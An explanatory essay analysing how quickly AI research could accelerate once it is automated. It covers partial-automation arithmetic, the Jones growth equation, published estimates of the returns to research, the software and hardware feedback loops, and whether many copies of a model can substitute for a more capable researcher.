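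The two AI cases in the survey showed no jump of more than ten years' progress. The best chess programs improved without one between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won a well-known competition in 2012, was not one either, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. These cases offer limited reassurance, because the survey would not count a model two or three years ahead of its time, and AI improves so quickly that such a model would be a shock.

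Nuclear weapons are the clearest example on Yudkowsky's side. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace points out that they depend on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, but also that they used a newly discovered physical process and cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so the threshold may not explain the whole jump.

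The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better example of how steady progress can produce a jump. The plane crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 already had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner six years later. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend.

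AI research could contain a hurdle of this kind. A model that goes wrong halfway through every long experiment may be no use for running experiments, however good its individual steps are, and a modest gain in reliability could then make years of earlier progress usable at once. Christiano similarly thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. But unlike crossing the Atlantic, which a plane either does or doesn't do, AI research consists of many tasks, and a model can help with some of them long before it can do the rest.

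### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, divided among tasks such as choosing ideas, writing code, fixing bugs and interpreting results. Every task has to be done, and extra work on one cannot replace work on another. If AI instantly does the tasks that used to take 50 of those days, the project takes 50 days and the team works twice as fast. If AI does 90 days' worth, the project takes 10 days and the team works ten times as fast. If it does 99 days' worth, the project takes one day and the team works 100 times as fast.

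If a is the automated share, the speed-up is 1/(1−a). The table compares this with the speed-up in a more realistic case, where AI does the automated work 20 times as fast as people did.

| Automated share | Speed-up if automated work takes no time | Speed-up if AI works 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

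The simple formula gives an infinite speed-up at full automation because it treats AI's work as instant, so it overstates the importance of the last human task. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, automating the final 1% of the work raises the speed-up from 16.8 to 20, a gain of 19%. If AI works 1,000 times as fast, the same step raises it from about 91 to 1,000. The last bit of human work therefore matters most when AI is already far faster than people.

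The shape of the acceleration depends on the order in which tasks are automated. Suppose the human share halves every year, from 100% to 50%, 25% and 12.5%. By the simple formula, research is 2, 4 and 8 times as fast after one, two and three years, and 128 times as fast after seven. This growth is exponential, with no jump. Someone who followed only the automated share would see it rise by 50 points in the first year and by less than one point in the seventh, and might conclude that automation was stalling.

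Now suppose that AI automates 40% of the work and then stalls, because everything else depends on one missing ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, research is only about 1.6 times as fast as it was before automation. When a new model gains the missing ability, it automates the remaining 60% all at once, and the speed-up jumps from 1.6 to 20, much as in the single-system threshold model. If AI had stalled at 90% instead, the same final step would have raised the speed-up from 6.9 to 20, a less than threefold increase.

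Research can also speed up abruptly when the automated share of tasks rises steadily. If the share grows from zero by ten percentage points a year, the simple formula gives only a twofold speed-up after five years, but a fivefold one after eight and a tenfold one after nine. Yudkowsky is right that smooth progress on one measure can look sudden on another. But even on this path, research is already going ten times as fast a year before full automation.

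A path without jumps can still be fast, because faster research should bring the next round of automation sooner. If the first halving of the human share takes 12 months and each halving doubles the speed of research, the next takes 6 months and the one after it 3, which are the intervals Christiano suggested. Any number of these halvings would fit within 24 months, although the speed of the AI's own work would limit the speedup before then.

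These estimates assume that people whose tasks disappear can help with the tasks that remain. If AI takes over the coding but the programmers cannot choose experiments, the researchers who do choose them will get through no more projects than before. The estimates also assume that no task can replace another, which tends to make them too low. If coding took almost no effort, a laboratory could try ten rough ideas instead of thinking hard about one. As a rough guide, AI was doing 26% of the research work at Anthropic in August 2026, which would correspond to a speed-up of about 1.35 by the simple formula. That figure leaves out gains in AI's efficiency, which Tadepalli's model also counts.

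### What decides how the last tasks fall

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes how long the handover from people to AI takes from how much faster progress is at the end of it than at the start. To define when the handover starts and ends, Forethought compares how much 1% more AI researchers would speed up progress with how much 1% more human researchers would. The handover begins when the speed-up from extra AI researchers first exceeds a tenth of the speed-up from extra human researchers, and ends when it exceeds nine-tenths. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but whichever are chosen, the handover could take anywhere from months to decades, and the pace could rise twofold or a hundredfold.

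Automation tends to be gradual when the tasks vary a lot, when nobody has yet collected data on them, and when each one takes a long time, because long tasks produce training data slowly. Forethought concludes that AI software research will probably be automated more suddenly than chip design or chip manufacturing. Its tasks are less varied and entirely virtual, much more data on them is available online, and the human experts already work at the companies that want to automate the research.

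This is the best argument for a fairly sudden handover, because it concerns the loop that most recent work on intelligence explosions is about. General training can also improve many abilities together. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that a lot of things seemed to click at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But some software research gets feedback much faster than the rest. A programmer can often find out within minutes whether code works, while a researcher who chooses the direction of a large project may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. By Forethought's own criteria, AI should learn work with slow feedback later. Some of the last tasks to be automated will probably be of this kind, and AI is unlikely to master them all at once.

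Training a leading model takes about three months, which also keeps the handover from being instantaneous, though developers can fine-tune an existing model much faster. If each new model halved the human share and a company trained four a year, research would speed up 16-fold in a year by the simple formula. People outside the company might find this hard to distinguish from a single model crossing a threshold, even though none had.

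Estimates of the total speed-up from automating software research range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative. The leading laboratories had a few hundred people working on software in early 2025. Automation could give them the equivalent of millions, but the time needed for experiments and training would limit the gain. If a 20-fold speed-up were spread evenly over five years, research would get about 82% faster each year. If it happened within six months, it would feel like an explosion caused by whichever model happened to come out at the time.

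AI would probably take over hardware work more slowly than software research. In interviews that Forethought cites, experts guessed that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as people might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over a year. Chip production would probably get the smallest initial boost, because new factories take time to build. But if AI takes over software research first and quickly becomes much more capable, chip companies could receive systems that can already do most of their work. They might then hand over that work very suddenly, because the gradual stage would have happened in software research.

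## How does research capacity feed on itself?

Most attempts to work out whether an automated research loop would pass break-even start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies.

### The growth equation

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that doubling the number of researchers would double a country's growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and modified the standard model to fit. Work on AI uses the equation in this form:

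rate of progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for software efficiency, so A doubles when better algorithms give the same performance with half the computing power.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.
- λ is the duplication effect. People who work at the same time partly repeat one another, so λ is at most one. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress.
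- β is idea difficulty. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A leaves the same researchers improving it at 71% of the previous percentage rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency has risen about 700-fold since 2019, measured by the training needed to match the language model GPT-2. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years.

Growth fades if the number of researchers, L, stays fixed, which is why Jones found that long-run growth depends on population growth. When L grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

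AI changes the equation because software can add to its own workforce. A company with computing power C can run a number of AI researchers proportional to C · A. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

rate of progress = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With the chips fixed, this rate rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls with A if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so a fully automated loop accelerates when r is above one.

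Below, r always means λ/β, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass one when λ = β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

The equation has no term for the ability of a single system. Ability enters only through the assumption that AI can do every part of the research. Progress then depends on the size of the workforce, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards the equation as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that helped more than making it cheaper. The equation therefore shows how the research-capacity model could work, but it can't show that the ability of individual systems is unimportant, because it leaves that ability out.

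### Why r above one need not mean fast

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the balance between growing research capacity and rising difficulty with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress stays at a constant pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the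 last.

The eight months depend on the numbers in the example, and other numbers above break-even give a much slower explosion. Suppose software efficiency takes 12 months to double when the automated loop begins, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2. The first doubling provides twice as many researchers, which by itself would make progress 52% faster. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which cancels most of the gain and leaves progress only 7% faster. The second doubling therefore takes 93% as long as the first, or about 11 months, and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before. All the doublings in this infinite series together take about 15 years.

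With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2 and each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, so the whole series of doublings takes about six years.

The loop may also start faster, because the research workforce grows suddenly when AI takes over the research. If research becomes eight times as fast, the first doubling takes six weeks instead of a year, and every later time shrinks by the same factor, so the 15 years become 22 months and the six years become about nine months. Because of duplication, an eightfold speed-up takes 32 times as many researchers when λ is 0.6, and 64 times as many when it is 0.5. The workforce of millions that Chan and colleagues describe would be more than enough, if experiments could keep up.

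The next table gives the time for ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 115% | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 10 years | 15 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 years | 11 months |
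| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 84% | 5.2 years | 8 months |

A slowing loop that starts eight times as fast finishes ten doublings in half the time that a loop with r = 2 takes from the old starting speed. Over those ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, starting speed matters more than whether the loop is above or below break-even. Eth and Davidson make a similar point with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

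Two loops with the same r can also run at different speeds, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to predict a date. Eth and Davidson's doubling times leave out duplication, which is equivalent to setting λ to one. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the doubling times then sum to 3.4 years instead of about six.

These calculations assume that r stays constant, but it must eventually fall because research can't improve anything beyond physical limits. Forethought guesses, with large uncertainty, that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching those limits. That is about 40 doublings, which would take 14 of the 15 years in the example with r = 1.2. The equation also assumes that each improvement takes effect immediately, although a new model takes months to train.

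The returns could fall much sooner if AI is good at improving only part of the software, because the rest would soon use most of the computing power. Some components also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can improve only twofold. They expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for reasons like this.

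### Estimating the returns

Nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated loop, but researchers can use the record of human research as a substitute. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch AI got a median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates of r were 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimisation problems and 3.5 for those that solve logical puzzles.

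Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better fine-tuning and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. They count a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made all of this progress while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson reduce the range to 0.5 to 2 for a loop with fixed chips. The adjustments are judgements, and they largely cancel out, so the final range is close to the one for image recognition that they started from.

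Chess gives a lower figure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the Jones equation to Stockfish, a leading chess program, and got a central estimate of r below one, at about 0.83. Chess has the best data on progress because ratings track the strength of chess programs over time, whereas researchers usually have only an average growth rate for language models. But chess is a narrow problem, and it is a weaker guide to language models than image recognition is.

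Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r using two measures of research effort. When they counted published papers, their central estimates were above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. Their second measure combined OpenAI's spending on computing with its staff numbers after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. The spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and the staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They give computing two-thirds of the weight, which makes r about 0.96.

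Tadepalli bases his estimate mainly on the cost of running a model. He argues that this is the relevant efficiency because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central value of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Source | What the estimate covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
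| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
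| Eth and Davidson | AI software, chips fixed | none given | 0.5–2 |

Almost every range includes 1, so the evidence does not show whether an automated loop would accelerate. The studies roughly agree, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they share much of their data and several draw on computer vision.

Some of the errors probably make r look too low. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and AI companies build on academic work. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies. Including it would therefore lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

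The fixed supply of chips works in the opposite direction, and it is the bigger problem. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI researchers had no more computing power for experiments than before, r would effectively fall by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates below one. Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. In one study that Tadepalli cites, researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of the scale of training. Tadepalli's calculation would give an r of about 0.1 using that figure alone, and about 1.4 using the fall in the cost of running models instead.

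One good reply, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suited it, and past data cannot show how many of those exist. Ho and Whitfill want to find out by experiment, for instance by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software.

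In Tadepalli's model, an explosion before research is fully automated also requires the automated share to rise fast enough, which means a second return must exceed one. His central estimate for this second return is 3.45, so slow efficiency gains are the likelier obstacle. Both returns exceed one in 49% of his 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs, though he warns against reading that share as the probability of an explosion.

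Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply r by both how much capability rises with efficiency and how much research effort rises with capability. In their data, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capability index. With r at about one, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1% for the acceleration to sustain itself, which gives their threshold of 15% per point. They get the current figure of 9% by spreading the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true average over that period was probably further below the threshold. But the return on the most recent points could be higher than the average.

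### Software, chip technology and chip production

So far this section has assumed a fixed supply of chips. Of the three feedback loops that Forethought distinguishes, only the software loop works by raising A. Of the other two, one raises the computing power of each chip through better designs, and the other raises the number of chips by using robots to build and run factories.

More computing power speeds up software research far more than the same proportional gain in software efficiency does, because efficiency gains use up the easier ideas. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency makes software progress 7% faster, while doubling the number of chips makes it 52% faster.

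A growing supply of chips can also sustain a software loop that would otherwise fade. In the loop with r = 0.71, each doubling of software efficiency takes 15% longer than the last. But if the number of chips doubles every two years, the growth of software efficiency settles at two and a half doublings for every doubling of chips, or one about every ten months. Progress then stays fast, without accelerating, for as long as the number of chips keeps doubling at that rate. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, and people have done most of the work behind that growth.

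The three loops differ in how long one cycle takes, how likely each is to accelerate by itself, and how much room each has for improvement. The likelihoods and the room for improvement are Forethought's rough guesses, and the likelihoods don't account for obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
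| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop, chip technology, is the most likely to accelerate. On the historical evidence, each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much higher return than any recent central estimate for software. But this figure counts every input to hardware research, including laboratories and equipment, and AI would supply only the thinking.

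Chip production can reach break-even with hardly any new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Doubling the inputs therefore doubles the output, and any improvement in the robots' design raises the return above one. Scarce raw materials could lower the return again, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone may do so together. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from the software and chip technology loops combined, and a 90% chance from all three loops.

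Money creates another loop, which doesn't need AI to design or build chips. A better model earns more revenue, which the company spends on chips and data for the next one. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would pass break-even if the loops through spending added 0.3. They consider it self-evident that the loop through money is already operating inside AI companies. Revenue at these companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of the spending, so the loop depends partly on what they expect AI to earn.

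The pace of an explosion would depend on which feedback loops drive it. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the hardware loops take over later, driving more gradual progress. In another, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to start an explosion, so it has to wait for robots and factories. Construction times would at first hold it to about the speed of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, but its doubling time would eventually fall to months or less.

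## Can many copies do the work of a better researcher?

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so doubling a model's productivity adds as much as running a second copy of the original. People who expect one very able system to set off an intelligence explosion usually reject this equivalence, because they think there is some research that no number of less able systems could do.

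Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways a system could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the work they can do.

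*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, compares speed with numbers using the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner. A collective needs work that it can divide, and it spends some of its effort on communication. The guide therefore suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective. The one exception it considers is that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

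Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence would be best at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually create the others. The distinction therefore doesn't matter for what AI could ultimately achieve, but it matters a lot for takeoff speed, because a collective might need ten weeks or ten years to invent a mind of higher quality.

### Superintelligence as an organisation

Genewein and colleagues count a system as ASI only if it reliably outperforms an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so in about a tenth of the time or less. The hypothetical experts have only 2010 technology, so they can't build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

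AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, uses a lower bar, requiring AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A large laboratory could still outperform a system that meets this bar, which is the same gap as in Good's argument. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could therefore give different takeoff speeds because one measures to an earlier endpoint.

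A collective could also meet the higher bar for ASI even if every member were only as able as a person, because Genewein and colleagues count millions of instances as one system. They describe AGI-level agents that form something like a fully automated company, break a problem into parts and give each part to the agent best suited to it. This would avoid some limits of a single model, such as how much text it can consider at once. The organisation could also form without a designer if agents bought and sold services in a market.

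Specialisation frees up resources, which the collective can use to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every relevant physics text.

AI collectives would have some advantages that no human organisation has. People pass on what they know by talking and writing, which is slow and loses a lot. A developer can copy an AI's memory along with its program, so a new copy starts with everything the original has learned. The developer can train one copy as a specialist, run thousands of it for a week and then pause them all without losing anything. Copies of the same model can even pool what they learn directly: each one works out how its own experience should change the model's internal settings, and the developer applies the average change to all of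 them. It is as if a thousand doctors each saw 20 patients in a day and woke up the next morning with the experience of 20,000. (The comparison flatters the copies a little, because watching what happened to someone else is not always enough to learn how to act.)

Communication would be easier too. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

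All this should make a group of AI systems much more effective than the same number of equally able people, but it also tends to make the members alike. Human groups benefit from the differences between specialists as well as from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much copies of one language model can benefit from being given different instructions. They think today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of early-stage research judgement, a team of copies of one model proposed much the same experiments as a single copy did.

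Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to ASI. This is a persuasive description of the endpoint, but it leaves open how much many copies of a weaker system could contribute to research, which matters more for how an explosion would start.

### The exceptional researcher

Tadepalli illustrates the objection with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

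A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 5* takes the objection much further. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and only a tiny fraction of today's intellectuals, yet it produced Newton. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists produce.

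These figures are poor evidence that adding researchers doesn't help. Lists of great advances have room for only so many entries per generation, and earlier scientists had easier discoveries left to make. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, described how quickly discoveries get harder. The first experiments needed a sheet of graphene with a few wires attached. Some years later, a publishable experiment needed several layers stacked in exact positions, with every surface perfectly clean. The same reader doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Chan and colleagues similarly expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if the field had a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

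A famous scientist's contribution is also easy to overestimate. Watson and Crick were racing other groups to find the structure of DNA, and the commenter who praised Newton's century thought that anyone with the right tools would have found it within months. If so, their ability brought the discovery forward by months. An exceptional researcher is irreplaceable only if others would have taken much longer to make the discovery or would never have made it.

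Suppose an excellent researcher has an even chance of solving a certain problem in a month, and a mediocre one has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If 693 mediocre researchers work on it independently, there is also an even chance that at least one succeeds. But someone has to recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and the attempts have to differ. If the 693 are copies that all make the same mistake, their joint chance is hardly better than one in a thousand. And if each has no chance of solving the problem, adding more doesn't help.

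Large groups are therefore better suited to work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, than to choosing research directions.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a formula for trading off the quality of AI researchers against their number. They treat effective AI labour as C^γ · K, where K is the computing power that runs AI researchers, C is the model's capability, and γ measures how much greater capability is worth relative to more computing power. When they measure capability with Epoch AI's index, existing estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Each extra point on the index is then worth as much as having 16% to 35% more copies. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, one copy of the later model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the earlier one, if both cost the same to run.

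That range is wide and itself uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and models. A deeper problem is that the formula assumes an answer to the objection. However large the gap between two models, C^γ · K always gives some finite number of copies that makes up for it. An exchange rate between two similar models might be accurate, but multiplying many such rates together does not show that the weakest model could ever do the strongest one's work. Cunningham and colleagues also say that it is not obvious how capability turns into research progress, because that depends on "the returns to intelligence", which nobody understands well.

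Direct comparisons of models suggest that quality matters. *Scientist World* (2026) gave AI models the same computing budget and asked them to improve on methods from published papers or design new ones. The leading models won by making better use of the same resources, not just by using more computing power or making more attempts. This shows that, at the scale of the test, extra effort does not fully substitute for ability. The test doesn't show what a thousand times as much effort would have done.

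Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that better algorithms can provide more copies, faster copies or more intelligent ones. So if extra copies stopped helping, a company could use its next improvement to make its models more intelligent instead. It would have a problem if it ran out of ways to make them more intelligent while they still couldn't do some essential work.

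### A model with work that copies cannot do

Tadepalli builds the objection into a growth model. He keeps the Jones equation but replaces the number of researchers with research capacity, which depends on four quantities:

- α is the automated share. Only people can do the remaining tasks, and no number of copies helps with them.
- X is the supply of AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. It equals the computing power that runs AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency.
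- L is the supply of human labour.
- σ measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. At zero it cannot do so at all, and the closer σ is to one, the easier it becomes.

The tasks are complements, which means research needs all of them and σ is below one. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy.

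If the company divides its people and its AI labour among the tasks as well as possible, research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Under this formula, people do only the tasks that AI cannot. It applies as long as α is below X/(L+X). Above that point, AI labour is spread so thinly across the automated tasks that some people work on those tasks too, and research capacity is L + X.

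For example, if human labour is 1, an AI labour of 100 is 100 times what the whole human staff supplies. With σ = 0.61, the exponents are about 1.64 on the shares, −0.64 on the labour supplies and −1.56 on the whole bracket. If AI labour is 100 and AI can do half of the tasks, the human term is 0.321 and the AI term is 0.017. Raising their sum, 0.338, to the power −1.56 gives a research capacity of 5.5.

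Because the exponents on labour are negative, the scarcer kind of labour has the larger term. Raising AI labour from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the AI term from 0.017 to 0.0009 but leaves the human term unchanged, so research capacity rises only from 5.5 to 5.9.

The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The last column is the highest capacity that any amount of AI labour could produce.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 | AI labour 1,000 | AI labour 10,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
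|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 207 | 315 | 367 |
| 99% | 101 | 959 | 7,780 | 134,000 |

AI labour of 10,000 is plausible, since the workforce Chan and colleagues estimate would be about 10,000 times as large as a staff of 2,000.

The value of extra copies depends heavily on what share of the tasks they can do. When AI can do half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises research capacity by 8%. At 90%, the gain is still less than fivefold, but at 99%, the same increase in labour multiplies research capacity by 77.

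The limit in the last column is L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). When σ is zero and L is one, it reduces to 1/(1−α), the simple formula for partial automation. Tadepalli's limit is higher because he assumes tasks can partly replace one another.

### Why both have to keep growing

Research capacity cannot exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, or the limit that the remaining human tasks impose. Tadepalli's proof examines what happens to both limits as AI technology improves.

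Suppose each 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. With a fixed number of chips and people, the supply of AI labour then grows by η%, and the limit from human tasks rises by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of the two rates. It has to grow quickly enough to overcome idea difficulty, β, after the duplication effect, λ, has taken its share. The two returns that must exceed one are therefore:

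- Efficiency returns: λη/β
- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the same quantity as r, except that η allows for a measure of technology other than efficiency itself.

If efficiency grows quickly but the share of work that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, the company ends up with a vast AI workforce held up by the human work. Economists call it a Baumol effect when the slowest-improving part of a process comes to determine the pace of the whole.

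In the opposite case, AI takes over more and more tasks but never becomes more efficient. The number of AI researchers then stays the same while they have more work to cover. In the table, with AI labour fixed at 100, research capacity rises from 5.5 when 50% of tasks are automated to 68 at 90% and 101 at 99%. After that it cannot rise, and progress fades as it does in the Jones equation with a fixed number of researchers.

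Reaching 101 would still be an 18-fold increase in research capacity. Tadepalli's conditions concern whether acceleration can continue indefinitely, so a loop that fails them could produce a very large acceleration first.

### What the estimates can bear

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns is based on AI efficiency rising about 2.51-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.36-fold a year. At that rate of return, each doubling of cumulative research would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain an intelligence explosion needs.

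The automated share is much harder to measure. Anthropic has divided its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

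From 2023 to the release of the data he uses, the time horizon doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which cannot contribute when the supply of chips is fixed. To estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks, he uses the tasks in METR's tests that skilled people completed. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people do 50 of every 100 hours of work, one doubling leaves them with 20 hours and the next with eight.

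This is how he arrives at capability returns of 3.45. Both returns exceed one in 49% of his simulations, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold, and the result is very sensitive to them. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

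The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit still holds under some pessimistic assumptions about capability. If one task could not make up for another, so that σ was zero, his central figures would still give capability returns of about 1.35. If he kept σ at 0.61 but used his lowest estimate of how much work each doubling of the time horizon automates, the returns would be about 1.37. They fall to about 0.5 only if he makes both changes.

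But these checks assume that the time horizon measures research ability, which is the least reliable assumption in the calibration. The estimate for long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can take months. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

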